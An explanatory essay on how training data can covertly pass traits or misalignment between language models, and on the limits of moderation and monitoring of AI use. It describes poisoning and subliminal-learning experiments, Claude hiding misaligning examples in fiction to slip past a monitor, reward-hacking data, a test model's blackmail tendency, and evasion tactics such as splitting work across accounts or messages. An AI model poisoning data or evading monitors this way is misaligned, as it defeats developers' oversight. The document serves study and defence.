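AI developers also train models on text from other models. A large model answers thousands of questions, and a smaller or newer one learns to imitate the answers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes training on such text as increasingly common. A developer can screen the text much as a platform screens posts, by having a classifier or another model read each example and throwing out any that look harmful.

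But the new model learns from all the examples together. Suppose a furniture shop trains a chatbot on 10,000 replies to customers. In each case, two products would have suited the customer equally well, and the reply recommends the more expensive one. Each reply is sound advice on its own, and none mentions a rule about prices, but the chatbot will probably still learn to push expensive furniture.

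### Facts about one person

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on biographical facts that all matched one historical figure. Each fact was innocuous and true of many people, but only that figure fit all of them. The model adopted the figure's persona. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that benign-seeming data can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning it behaves badly even on subjects unrelated to its training.

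*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that ninety examples were enough to produce the persona. When Betley and colleagues added 3,000 ordinary examples that the model had written itself, the persona appeared only if the prompt contained a trigger that had accompanied the ninety examples. Otherwise, the model seemed normal.

The same group also trained GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, to name birds using 208 obsolete American names from an 1838 book. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when discussing other subjects. One outdated name could pass for a small mistake, but all 208 together suggest a writer from the 1830s. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

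### Preferences passed on through numbers

A reader who saw all 208 bird names might guess what they had in common, but in a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, the examples had no visible connection with what the model learned. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. Gisler and colleagues report that the share of times the student chose owls as its favourite animal rose by 48 percentage points. Lists from a misaligned teacher also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

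The teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it picks, so the teacher doesn't have to hide a message in them for the student to pick up its bias. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, suggest that the student reproduces the unusual pattern of digits by taking on the bias that caused it. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens only when the teacher and student start out as the same model.

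Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary prose. Teachers based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and the researchers trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. Compared with control students, whose teacher had no favourite animal, students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often, and students of the eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11 points more often. Wolves and elephants gained two or three points, and owls showed no clear effect.

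The researchers then replaced the neutral sentences with insults, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". Student models trained by the teacher model that favored dolphins still chose dolphins 18 points more often than the controls did. Anyone screening that training set would have read thousands of sentences against dolphins and might reasonably have worried about a bias against them.

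The effect is fragile, though. In Nief and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also tended to weaken or vanish when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Clarke and colleagues did see a trait pass to a fully retrained model, but in most runs it faded as training went on. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that misalignment did not transfer reliably, so there is stronger evidence that a favourite animal can be passed on than that dangerous behaviour can.

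### Testing the screen

Balcells Obeso and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, gave Claude the task of producing examples that would misalign a small research model trained on them, without triggering a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play, which a screen can't simply reject because ordinary fiction also depicts harmful behaviour.

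The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage by allowing practice against the monitor. An outsider would not normally have that access, and Anthropic says that monitoring is only one of its defences. The result shows that harmful data can pass the screening, but gives little idea of how often this would happen by accident.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, separately on 12 datasets, each giving a false outcome for one news event. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The same two screens flagged 76% to 99% of openly bad medical and financial advice, so they were working as intended.

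Many of the trained models became misaligned on unrelated questions. The misalignment was generally worst when a model's answers gave the false outcome while its internal activity still favoured the true one. In a related experiment with mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

Fact-checking could have caught these examples, because each contained something false, but it would not have shown which data was most dangerous. The researchers wrote two versions of each false story. A detector that reads a model's internal activity picked up the falsehood in both about equally, but one version caused more misalignment than the other for 11 of the 12 events.

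*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) used training data that would have given a fact-checker much less to object to. One of its datasets contained 1,000 examples from fields such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. A dairy farmer, for example, has good reason to prefer female calves. The researchers had a judge model remove any misaligned examples, generally less than 1% of the total, and trained four open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters on the rest.

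The models' share of misaligned answers to questions about fairness between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Training on examples in which sharing data was appropriate, as it often is in research, raised the share of misaligned answers to questions about privacy from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

These test questions closely resembled the training examples. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the problem but did not remove it. The models did about as well as before on general safety tests. Adding general safety examples to the privacy training did not reliably help, even at four times the size of the original dataset, but adding examples about the affected subject did.

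### Clean data that makes poisoned data work

All of these datasets changed a model without any help. Clarke and colleagues found examples that did almost nothing until they added harmless ones.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on them never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. A student model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

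The extra training alone doesn't explain the change. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many of those lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from both kinds of list.

A new clerk who has seen only letters to Michael, all with an odd sign-off, can't tell whether the sign-off is for Michael or for everyone. Seeing letters to other customers with the usual sign-off would settle the question. Similarly, a student that has seen only Michael's lists tends to associate the hidden trait with making lists, so the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists for other names shift the association to Michael's name.

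Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model. When the clean examples are of the same kind as the poisoned ones, the share of the teacher's trait that appears in response to the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. The match with the observed 72% is little evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula also does not explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned German without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

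The researchers found the same pattern in three other settings, including the old bird names and a small network that reads handwritten digits.

| What the model learned to do | Poisoned data without the clean examples | With clean examples | With clean examples, but no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Adopt a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
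| Give misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Read other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The misalignment result is the smallest but the most relevant to safety. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, with an instruction to do so. Developers sometimes add such instructions as a precaution, hoping the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. After training on 970 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, after training on a fifth as many poisoned examples (194) mixed with 776 clean ones.

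A careful reader could spot the cheating in those examples, unlike the German in the lists of numbers. But reading the whole batch, or even training a test model on it, would not have revealed what effect it could have when mixed with other data. The developer would have to test the combination of data used to train the final model.

### From experiments to real training

These experiments can establish cause and effect, which the studies of people could not. Meta's researchers could not tell whether certain Instagram posts made teenagers unhappy with their bodies or whether unhappy teenagers sought them out. A model doesn't choose its training data, and researchers can train several copies on datasets that differ in one respect. The experiments therefore show directly that a set of examples can have an effect that the examples don't have separately. They are much weaker evidence about teenagers,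 who don't learn from a feed the way a model learns from a dataset.

Most of the models were also small. Clarke and colleagues used language models with about four and eight billion parameters, though Betley's and Cloud's groups found effects in larger commercial models too. Researchers built nearly all the datasets to produce the effect, but deliberate construction isn't always necessary, since Bakman and colleagues found context confusion with Dolly, an existing public dataset.

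Google DeepMind has had a similar problem with its Gemini models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering training examples often does surprisingly little to remove unwanted traits, such as confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know exactly which features of the data cause the traits.

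A developer can instead look for the damage in the trained model, which is how all these researchers found it, but it is hard to know what to test for. The student that answers Michael in German seems normal to everyone else, and Bakman and colleagues' models would have passed a general safety test. Some researchers look for signals in averages across a whole dataset, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. That would have worked well on the dolphin-loving teacher, because it was instructed to bring its love of dolphins into its answers.

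## What a single output can and cannot reveal

A screener who read the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases one by one would have found nothing in them about dolphins. A more careful screener might have noticed some oddity of style, but even a perfect reader can learn only a limited amount from one text. Statisticians can calculate that limit by treating moderation as a test between two sources of text. The moderator sees a text and has to guess whether it came from ordinary users or from a malicious operation, such as the propaganda office that orders French translations of gloomy news.

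### The limit for one text

Suppose that 55% of the office's translations end on a gloomy note, compared with half of ordinary news translations, and that the two sources otherwise produce the same kinds of text in the same proportions.

The total variation distance measures how different two sources are. It is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. It is 0 for sources that produce every text with the same probability and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. In this example, the set of texts with gloomy endings gives the largest gap, 0.05.

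The texts that a classifier flags are also a set. The office's probability of producing a text in that set is the detection rate, and the ordinary users' probability is the false-positive rate. The gap between these rates therefore can't exceed the distance:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives this bound from Le Cam's lemma and uses it to study how well software can tell AI-written text from human writing. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the bound to images. The bound holds for any classifier, even one built with exact knowledge of how often each source writes each text. In practice, developers know much less, because they have to learn what operations write from the ones they have caught.

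The table shows what three rules would achieve against the office.

| Rule | Ordinary texts flagged | Office's texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% |
| Flag every gloomy ending | 50% | 55% |
| Flag one gloomy ending in fifty, picked at random | 1% | 1.1% |

The second rule reaches the limit, but no company could use it, because it flags half of all innocent translations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the bound would allow a detection rate of up to 6%, but no rule can achieve more than 1.1% here. The office's translations are only 1.1 times as likely as an ordinary user's to have a gloomy ending. If 1 translation in 10,000 is the office's, the probability that one with a gloomy ending is the office's is about 1.1 in 10,000.

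If the office ordered the same mix of stories as everyone else, the distance would be 0. Any classifier would then flag the office's texts as often as other people's, so it would do no better than chance at telling them apart. But when harmful and harmless messages differ greatly, as with open threats, the bound allows a very good classifier.

### Adding up weak evidence

Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic about detection because a moderator often has more than one text, such as the posts of a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. If the posts are independent and the distance δ between two sources for a single post is above 0, the distance for a batch of posts grows towards 1 as the batch gets larger. The number of posts needed grows with 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the number.

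Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed for quality control in factories, combines such evidence efficiently. The moderator gives each account a score that starts at 1. A gloomy translation multiplies the score by 1.1 (0.55 / 0.50), and any other translation multiplies it by 0.9 (0.45 / 0.50). The score is how many times more likely the account's record would be if the account belonged to the office than if it belonged to an ordinary user.

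The moderator keeps going until the score crosses one of two thresholds. *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the formulas for them. For a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, they are:

- flag the account if the score reaches 0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000;
- clear the account if the score falls to 0.1 / 0.9999, or about 0.1.

The average number of translations this takes is the total evidence needed divided by the average evidence from each translation, measuring both in logarithms. Applied to the office, the formula in TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives:

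(0.9 ln 9,000 + 0.1 ln 0.1) / (0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9) ≈ 1,590

An office that ordered four hundred translations a month would reach that number in about four months. The test would clear an ordinary account sooner, after about 460 translations on average. A test that fixed the number of translations in advance would need about 2,500 to achieve the same error rates.

English hospitals show that this approach can work outside a factory. Patients die in good hospitals too, so a single death seldom reveals much about the quality of care. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College that accumulates evidence from routine hospital records, using a method related to Wald's. The system has produced monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007. Its early alerts helped trigger the first investigation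 into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. Staff assess each alert before they send it to a hospital.

The figure of 1,590 assumes that the translations are independent. If the office orders thirty stories about the same flood, most will probably end gloomily, so they will provide much less evidence than thirty unrelated stories would.

A more serious problem is that ordinary users differ. Suppose a newspaper's foreign desk also favors bad news, and 55% of its translations end gloomily. The test will flag the newspaper with the same 90% probability as the office. More translations would make the moderator more certain that the newspaper favors bad news, but would not show why.

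Some features are much more informative than gloom. Suppose 5% of the office's texts contain the phrase "Svetofor coalition" and ordinary translators never write it. The distance is again 0.05, but 45 translations will now catch the office 90% of the time, with no false positives. The 1/δ² rule therefore fits slight differences in common features better than rare phrases that only the office uses.

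### Splitting the work among accounts

If the office spreads 1,600 translations over 100 accounts, each account has only 16. Even if all 16 ended gloomily, the account's score would be 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6, far below 9,000. The moderator couldn't clear the account either, because 16 cheerful endings would lower the score only to 0.19. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the best possible test on 16 translations would catch about 4 in 10,000 of the office's accounts.

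Examining all the service's traffic wouldn't help much. If the service has a million accounts with 16 translations each, the office's accounts would raise the overall share of gloomy endings from 50% to 50.0005%. Chance alone typically moves the share by about 25 times that increase.

Recombining the 100 accounts would restore the evidence, but the moderator has to know which accounts to combine. Choosing the gloomiest ones would be a mistake. Among a million ordinary accounts, about 259 would have at least 15 gloomy endings out of 16 by chance. The office's accounts would average about nine, so the 100 gloomiest accounts would probably include none of the office's. The moderator needs another reason to link the accounts, such as shared registration details.

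### Pieces that reveal nothing by themselves

In the previous examples, each text contained a little evidence. Two items can also contain no evidence separately but a complete message together.

Suppose a baker wants to tell her sister which of six shops have sold out of plum cake. She tosses a coin six times and writes the results as a string of zeros and ones. She then writes a second string, copying the digit from the first string for each shop that still has cake and writing the opposite digit for each shop that has sold out.

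| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 | Shop 4 | Shop 5 | Shop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second string | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sold out? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Her sister compares the two strings, and wherever the digits differ, the shop has sold out. The first string is a record of coin tosses, and each digit of the second was equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the shop had cake. For someone who has only one of the strings, all 64 possible messages therefore remain exactly as likely as they were before.

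The distance in the bound is 0 between either string and coin tosses, so no classifier could do better than chance on one string. But two unrelated strings would have a probability of only 1/64 of spelling out this message, so the distance for the pair is 63/64, or about 0.98.

Wald's test would fail here if it scored each string separately, because each string would multiply the score by exactly 1, leaving it unchanged. A moderator who reviews several outputs together therefore has to compare them with one another as well as combine their individual scores.

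Few real cases are this extreme, and a customer who kept asking a chatbot for strings of random digits would attract some attention. But the French network GTG-54002 came close with its opposite versions of the same story. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which Claude received the work as ordinary-looking tasks, and the sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign.

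### Secrets made of public facts

Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did. Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the items don't reveal individually. An earlier order contained the same provision, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the head of the US Navy told his classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

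Not all specialists accept the idea. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that a compilation of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added something of substance, such as expert judgement. It reasons that if the items are freely available, an adversary can compile them too. It also argues that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so a compilation of such items does none either, just as zeros add up to zero.

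The baker's strings show what is wrong with the arithmetic, since neither string reveals anything alone but together they reveal everything. The practical argument still holds, though. The chapter cites a "keystone" principle of the US Department of Energy, which requires officials who divide a secret into parts to keep at least one part classified. For the baker, this means hiding either string.

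A government can follow the keystone principle because it holds all the pieces of its own secrets, but a moderator often has one piece and doesn't know whether others exist. To follow the principle, the moderator would have to withhold a translation or a list of coin tosses because it might complete something harmful.

It's also hard to decide how many pieces are too many. The chapter describes a hypothetical rule that leaves the location of one missile silo unclassified but classifies the locations of all 500. Nobody could explain how to treat a list of 23, or 498. Wald's test can be used to decide how many gloomy translations are too many, but only because someone has already chosen the error rates and assumed that all ordinary users behave alike.

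The government has often withheld records from the public on the grounds that harmless facts can combine into a picture that helps an enemy. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a law student, examined it in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* note. He told WNYC Studios that the argument has a "limitless character", because almost any fact could become dangerous when combined with another. It's also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government doesn't have to know who the enemy is or which other facts the enemy has.

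Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about deportation hearings after the September 2001 attacks. The government wanted to close all the hearings it considered of special interest, and the court let it do so without examining what each might reveal. The court said it couldn't itself see the mosaic. Pozen thought this was a strange reason to defer, because a judge should be able to follow an explanation of how the pieces fit together.

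When the interviewer suggested that intelligence agencies might know best which facts are dangerous, Pozen agreed that courts should give weight to their views but wanted judges to check whether the threat was realistic. He knew of only one Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that the government had lost after arguing the mosaic theory. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that it doesn't immediately disclose to their targets. The court did its own analysis, found the supposed danger unconvincing, and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases anyway, so its record doesn't show that the mosaic theory is especially persuasive.

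*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the theory's truth, which nobody disputes, from its use as an argument for withholding information. According to Charles Davis, a researcher interviewed by Defense Media Network, a range of government agencies have increasingly used the theory to keep information from the public, so the temptation to use it this way isn't limited to intelligence agencies. The distinction also matters for AI companies, because any translation could be part of a propaganda campaign, but that isn't a reason to refuse all translations.

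The 2009 order has two safeguards against this that a moderator could borrow. Officials must identify something that the compilation reveals and the separate items don't, and they must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. In moderation, the first safeguard would mean explaining what a set of accounts shows together before banning any of them.

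The same reasoning can also protect people from the government. Just Security describes opinions in which US Supreme Court justices Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor supported a version of it, considering how long surveillance lasted and how much it collected. Someone who sees a man enter a clinic learns little, but a month of his movements may reveal an illness. A company that looks for a campaign by combining a customer's harmless requests creates the same kind of picture of everyone it checks.

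### Whether a model can be safe by itself

A model that writes only harmless texts may still do harm if the information that makes a text harmful is often missing from the text itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, saying that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

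Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document, as emails between colleagues do every day. The malicious part is the document or web page, which the model that writes the email never sees. The only way a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

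Propagandists can have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading context themselves, so the summaries alone don't reveal the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be where people use the output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, can check the link in a phishing email. Making the model refuse more readily would block more innocent requests and still miss many criminals.

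*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models has instead concentrated on "upstream" safety, meaning dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

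Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. When an output would be dangerous for almost anyone to have, a moderator doesn't need to work out who asked for it, so the bound on telling two sources apart doesn't limit moderation.

They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the subject has agreed. They still think many developers are right to block all nudes. A developer can sometimes prevent harm without the missing information by refusing a whole category of requests, if the harm prevented outweighs the value of the innocent requests lost. Refusing the whole category is reasonable for nudes but not for emails.

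Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thinks choosing between them takes careful judgement and that blanket statements don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's title is more absolute than their essay, which says that training models to refuse harmful requests is useful, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

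A stronger objection is that developers do see some context. The Russian operators who had ChatGPT write up their campaign for their superiors revealed far more than a phishing email would. AI agents can see even more. The one that leaked a customer's details to a debt collector could have looked up the missing fact. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay when people mostly used models to produce text, and their argument is weaker for a model that also carries out the rest of the task.

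Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. They note that a company that runs its own model can review an account's past requests, and think this is much easier than building safety into the model. An account may have made hundreds of requests, and investigators can match its output to a campaign that has already appeared online. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that this is easier, but an account with only 16 gloomy translations would give investigators little evidence.

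### Theorems about filters

The bound on a single text concerns information the text doesn't contain. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit, in which the information is present but takes too much computing to find. They consider filters that check a language model's prompts or answers without access to the model's inner workings.

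Their main theorem is that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

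Requiring the filter to be faster than the model is realistic, because running a second large model on every request would be expensive. Ball and colleagues also argue that if a filter were as powerful as the model, its developers would have to ensure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use it instead of the model.

Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, but it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has direct access to the standard of harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that something like this could happen with a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that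 certain clients be excluded.

Both theorems show that troublesome models can exist, but not that today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a flaw that had once looked artificial. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, though the best classifiers do usually catch ordinary requests for something dangerous.

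Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences outside the model, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The filters Ball and colleagues consider check only prompts and answers, whereas an email scanner also checks the link that the criminal added later, which the model wouldn't have even if its judgement were better.

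## Monitoring conversations, accounts and patterns of use

An AI company can look beyond a single output to the whole conversation, the customer's account, all its users and other companies' findings. Looking more widely can reveal more harm, but it also means reading more of what innocent people write.

### Whole conversations

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes three ways to classify a conversation. A system can judge it once it is over, which is soon enough for deciding whether to review an account. It can also calculate a running score after each turn, where x₁ to xₜ are the messages so far:

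risk at turn t = P(harmful | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Or it can send an alert the first time this score passes a threshold, while there may still be time to step in. Datasets differ in which conversations they label harmful. Some include every attempt to get a model to break its rules, and others only the attempts that worked, so detection rates from different datasets aren't comparable.

Earlier messages help a classifier detect harmful conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined the internal activity of language models during conversations in which a user worked gradually towards a forbidden request. These conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on, and removing the earlier messages generally made the two harder to tell apart. Part of the improvement may arise simply because users state their aims more openly in later turns.

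Some classifiers detect little until the user makes an openly malicious request. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested classifiers that run on ordinary processors on 500 artificial conversations, each with five turns and an openly malicious request at the end. One classifier flagged every conversation, typically by the second turn. Another flagged 96% of them, but mostly at the last turn, and would have missed 71% if the user had stopped one turn earlier. The first result probably overstates how well that classifier works, because all the conversations were built from the same template and it could learn the template's wording.

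*Conf-Guard* (2026) addresses when to stop a conversation. Ideally, the user would see every acceptable answer and none of the harmful ones. A system can't judge an answer until the model has written it, so it has to hold each one back and check it before deciding whether to show it. The method aims to stop the conversation before the user sees a harmful answer, with a probability that the developer chooses. A system that ended every conversation before the first answer would also achieve that, so the developer also needs to know how many harmless answers the method withholds.

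*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a monitor for chats about mental health. The monitor's judgments almost perfectly matched those of human annotators on which conversations contained a risk, but matched less well on where the risk began. When at least two annotators thought a conversation was risky, they themselves chose the same starting point only 61.3% of the time. A monitor like this could reliably send conversations to a human reviewer, but would be less reliable at interrupting them when the risk begins.

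*TRACE* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having a model score conversations from 1 to 5 based on their direction. Under its rubric, the score must be at least 3 once the turns together reveal a harmful aim that no single turn would, even if the latest message has a harmless answer. It rises to 4 when a normal, helpful answer to the latest message would itself be harmful. To counter tone laundering, the model must not lower the score because the user adopts an academic or journalistic tone. It also must not raise the score just because the topic is sensitive, which matters to a crime novelist whose questions may well get darker as the plot develops.

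*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval data. A sign that appeared in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different signs tended to appear together. The paper concludes that one detection is not enough evidence of harm, but that repeated detections reveal something about the whole conversation. However, signs that tend to appear together are weaker evidence than the same number of independent signs.

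Reading the whole conversation at every turn is also expensive. If a conversation has n turns of equal length, the classifier reads one turn, then two, then three, and so on:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

Rereading the whole conversation after each turn means reading 5,050 turns for a 100-turn conversation, compared with 100 if the classifier reads each turn once. A system that saves its work on the earlier turns can avoid much of the repetition. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) had Claude score each exchange separately. The average of these scores closely tracked Claude's score for the whole conversation, so scoring exchanges separately may be good enough for ranking conversations, but it can't show how an earlier message changes the meaning of a later one.

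None of this would catch the propaganda office, because it can start a new conversation for each story.

### One account's history

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, which created a new monitoring problem. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier would give each click a harm score near zero, and the average of a thousand such scores would also be near zero.

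*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a two-stage solution that Anthropic published in 2025. First, a model summarizes each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and many screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what resulted. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report sorts possible harms by seriousness and cites the interactions that support its conclusions.

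Compressing each interaction into a summary makes it possible to review an account. An account with 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each contains 30 million tokens, far more than the model could process at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each reduce the total to 90,000.

A human reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding whether to warn or ban the user. The random sample is a useful precaution because, if the model's report is wrong about an account, the interactions it cites will probably be ones that fit the error.

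Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the account reports are harder to check because they contain more inference, but staff found them highly reliable in practice.

The good scores don't measure one kind of error. The first model summarizes each interaction without access to the others, so it can drop a detail that matters only in combination. "The user translated a news story about heating subsidies" is an accurate and complete summary, but it omits the gloomy ending. The baker's two strings of digits would both be summarized as "the user asked for random digits", and the second model could not recover the list of shops without plum cake.

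The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic gave the model examples of harmful behaviour but told it to flag other obvious harm too, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't among the examples. Excluding activity by people hired or known to test the system, the worst behaviour the monitoring found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is reassuring about the early users, but with so little misuse to find, the period was a weak test of how well the method detects serious cases.

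Anthropic has since summarised whole accounts in its work on hacking. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update Claude's classifiers. The most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the AI's work, and no longer by technical skill. How a user organises the work is easier to see in an account's history than in one request. Because the analysis covered only banned accounts, it can't show how many legitimate security researchers work the same way.

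### Patterns across all users

The spread of work across many accounts is a problem for any system that reviews them one by one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns across all of them. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software also records simple facts such as the number of turns.
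2. Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then forms k groups. It assigns each list to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
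5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges what is left in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing and move down to dark comedies.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations of average length this way would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Most of the cost comes from the first step, the only one that processes every conversation in full.

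Clio's developers tested its steps separately and together. For the combined test, they had Claude write nearly 39,000 conversations on known topics in 15 languages, then checked whether Clio matched each conversation to the right topic.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Conversations that didn't clearly fit their group | 5,904 assignments | 3% on average |
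| Correct topic, ordinary conversations | 19,476 artificial conversations | 94% |
| Correct topic, worrying conversations | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% |
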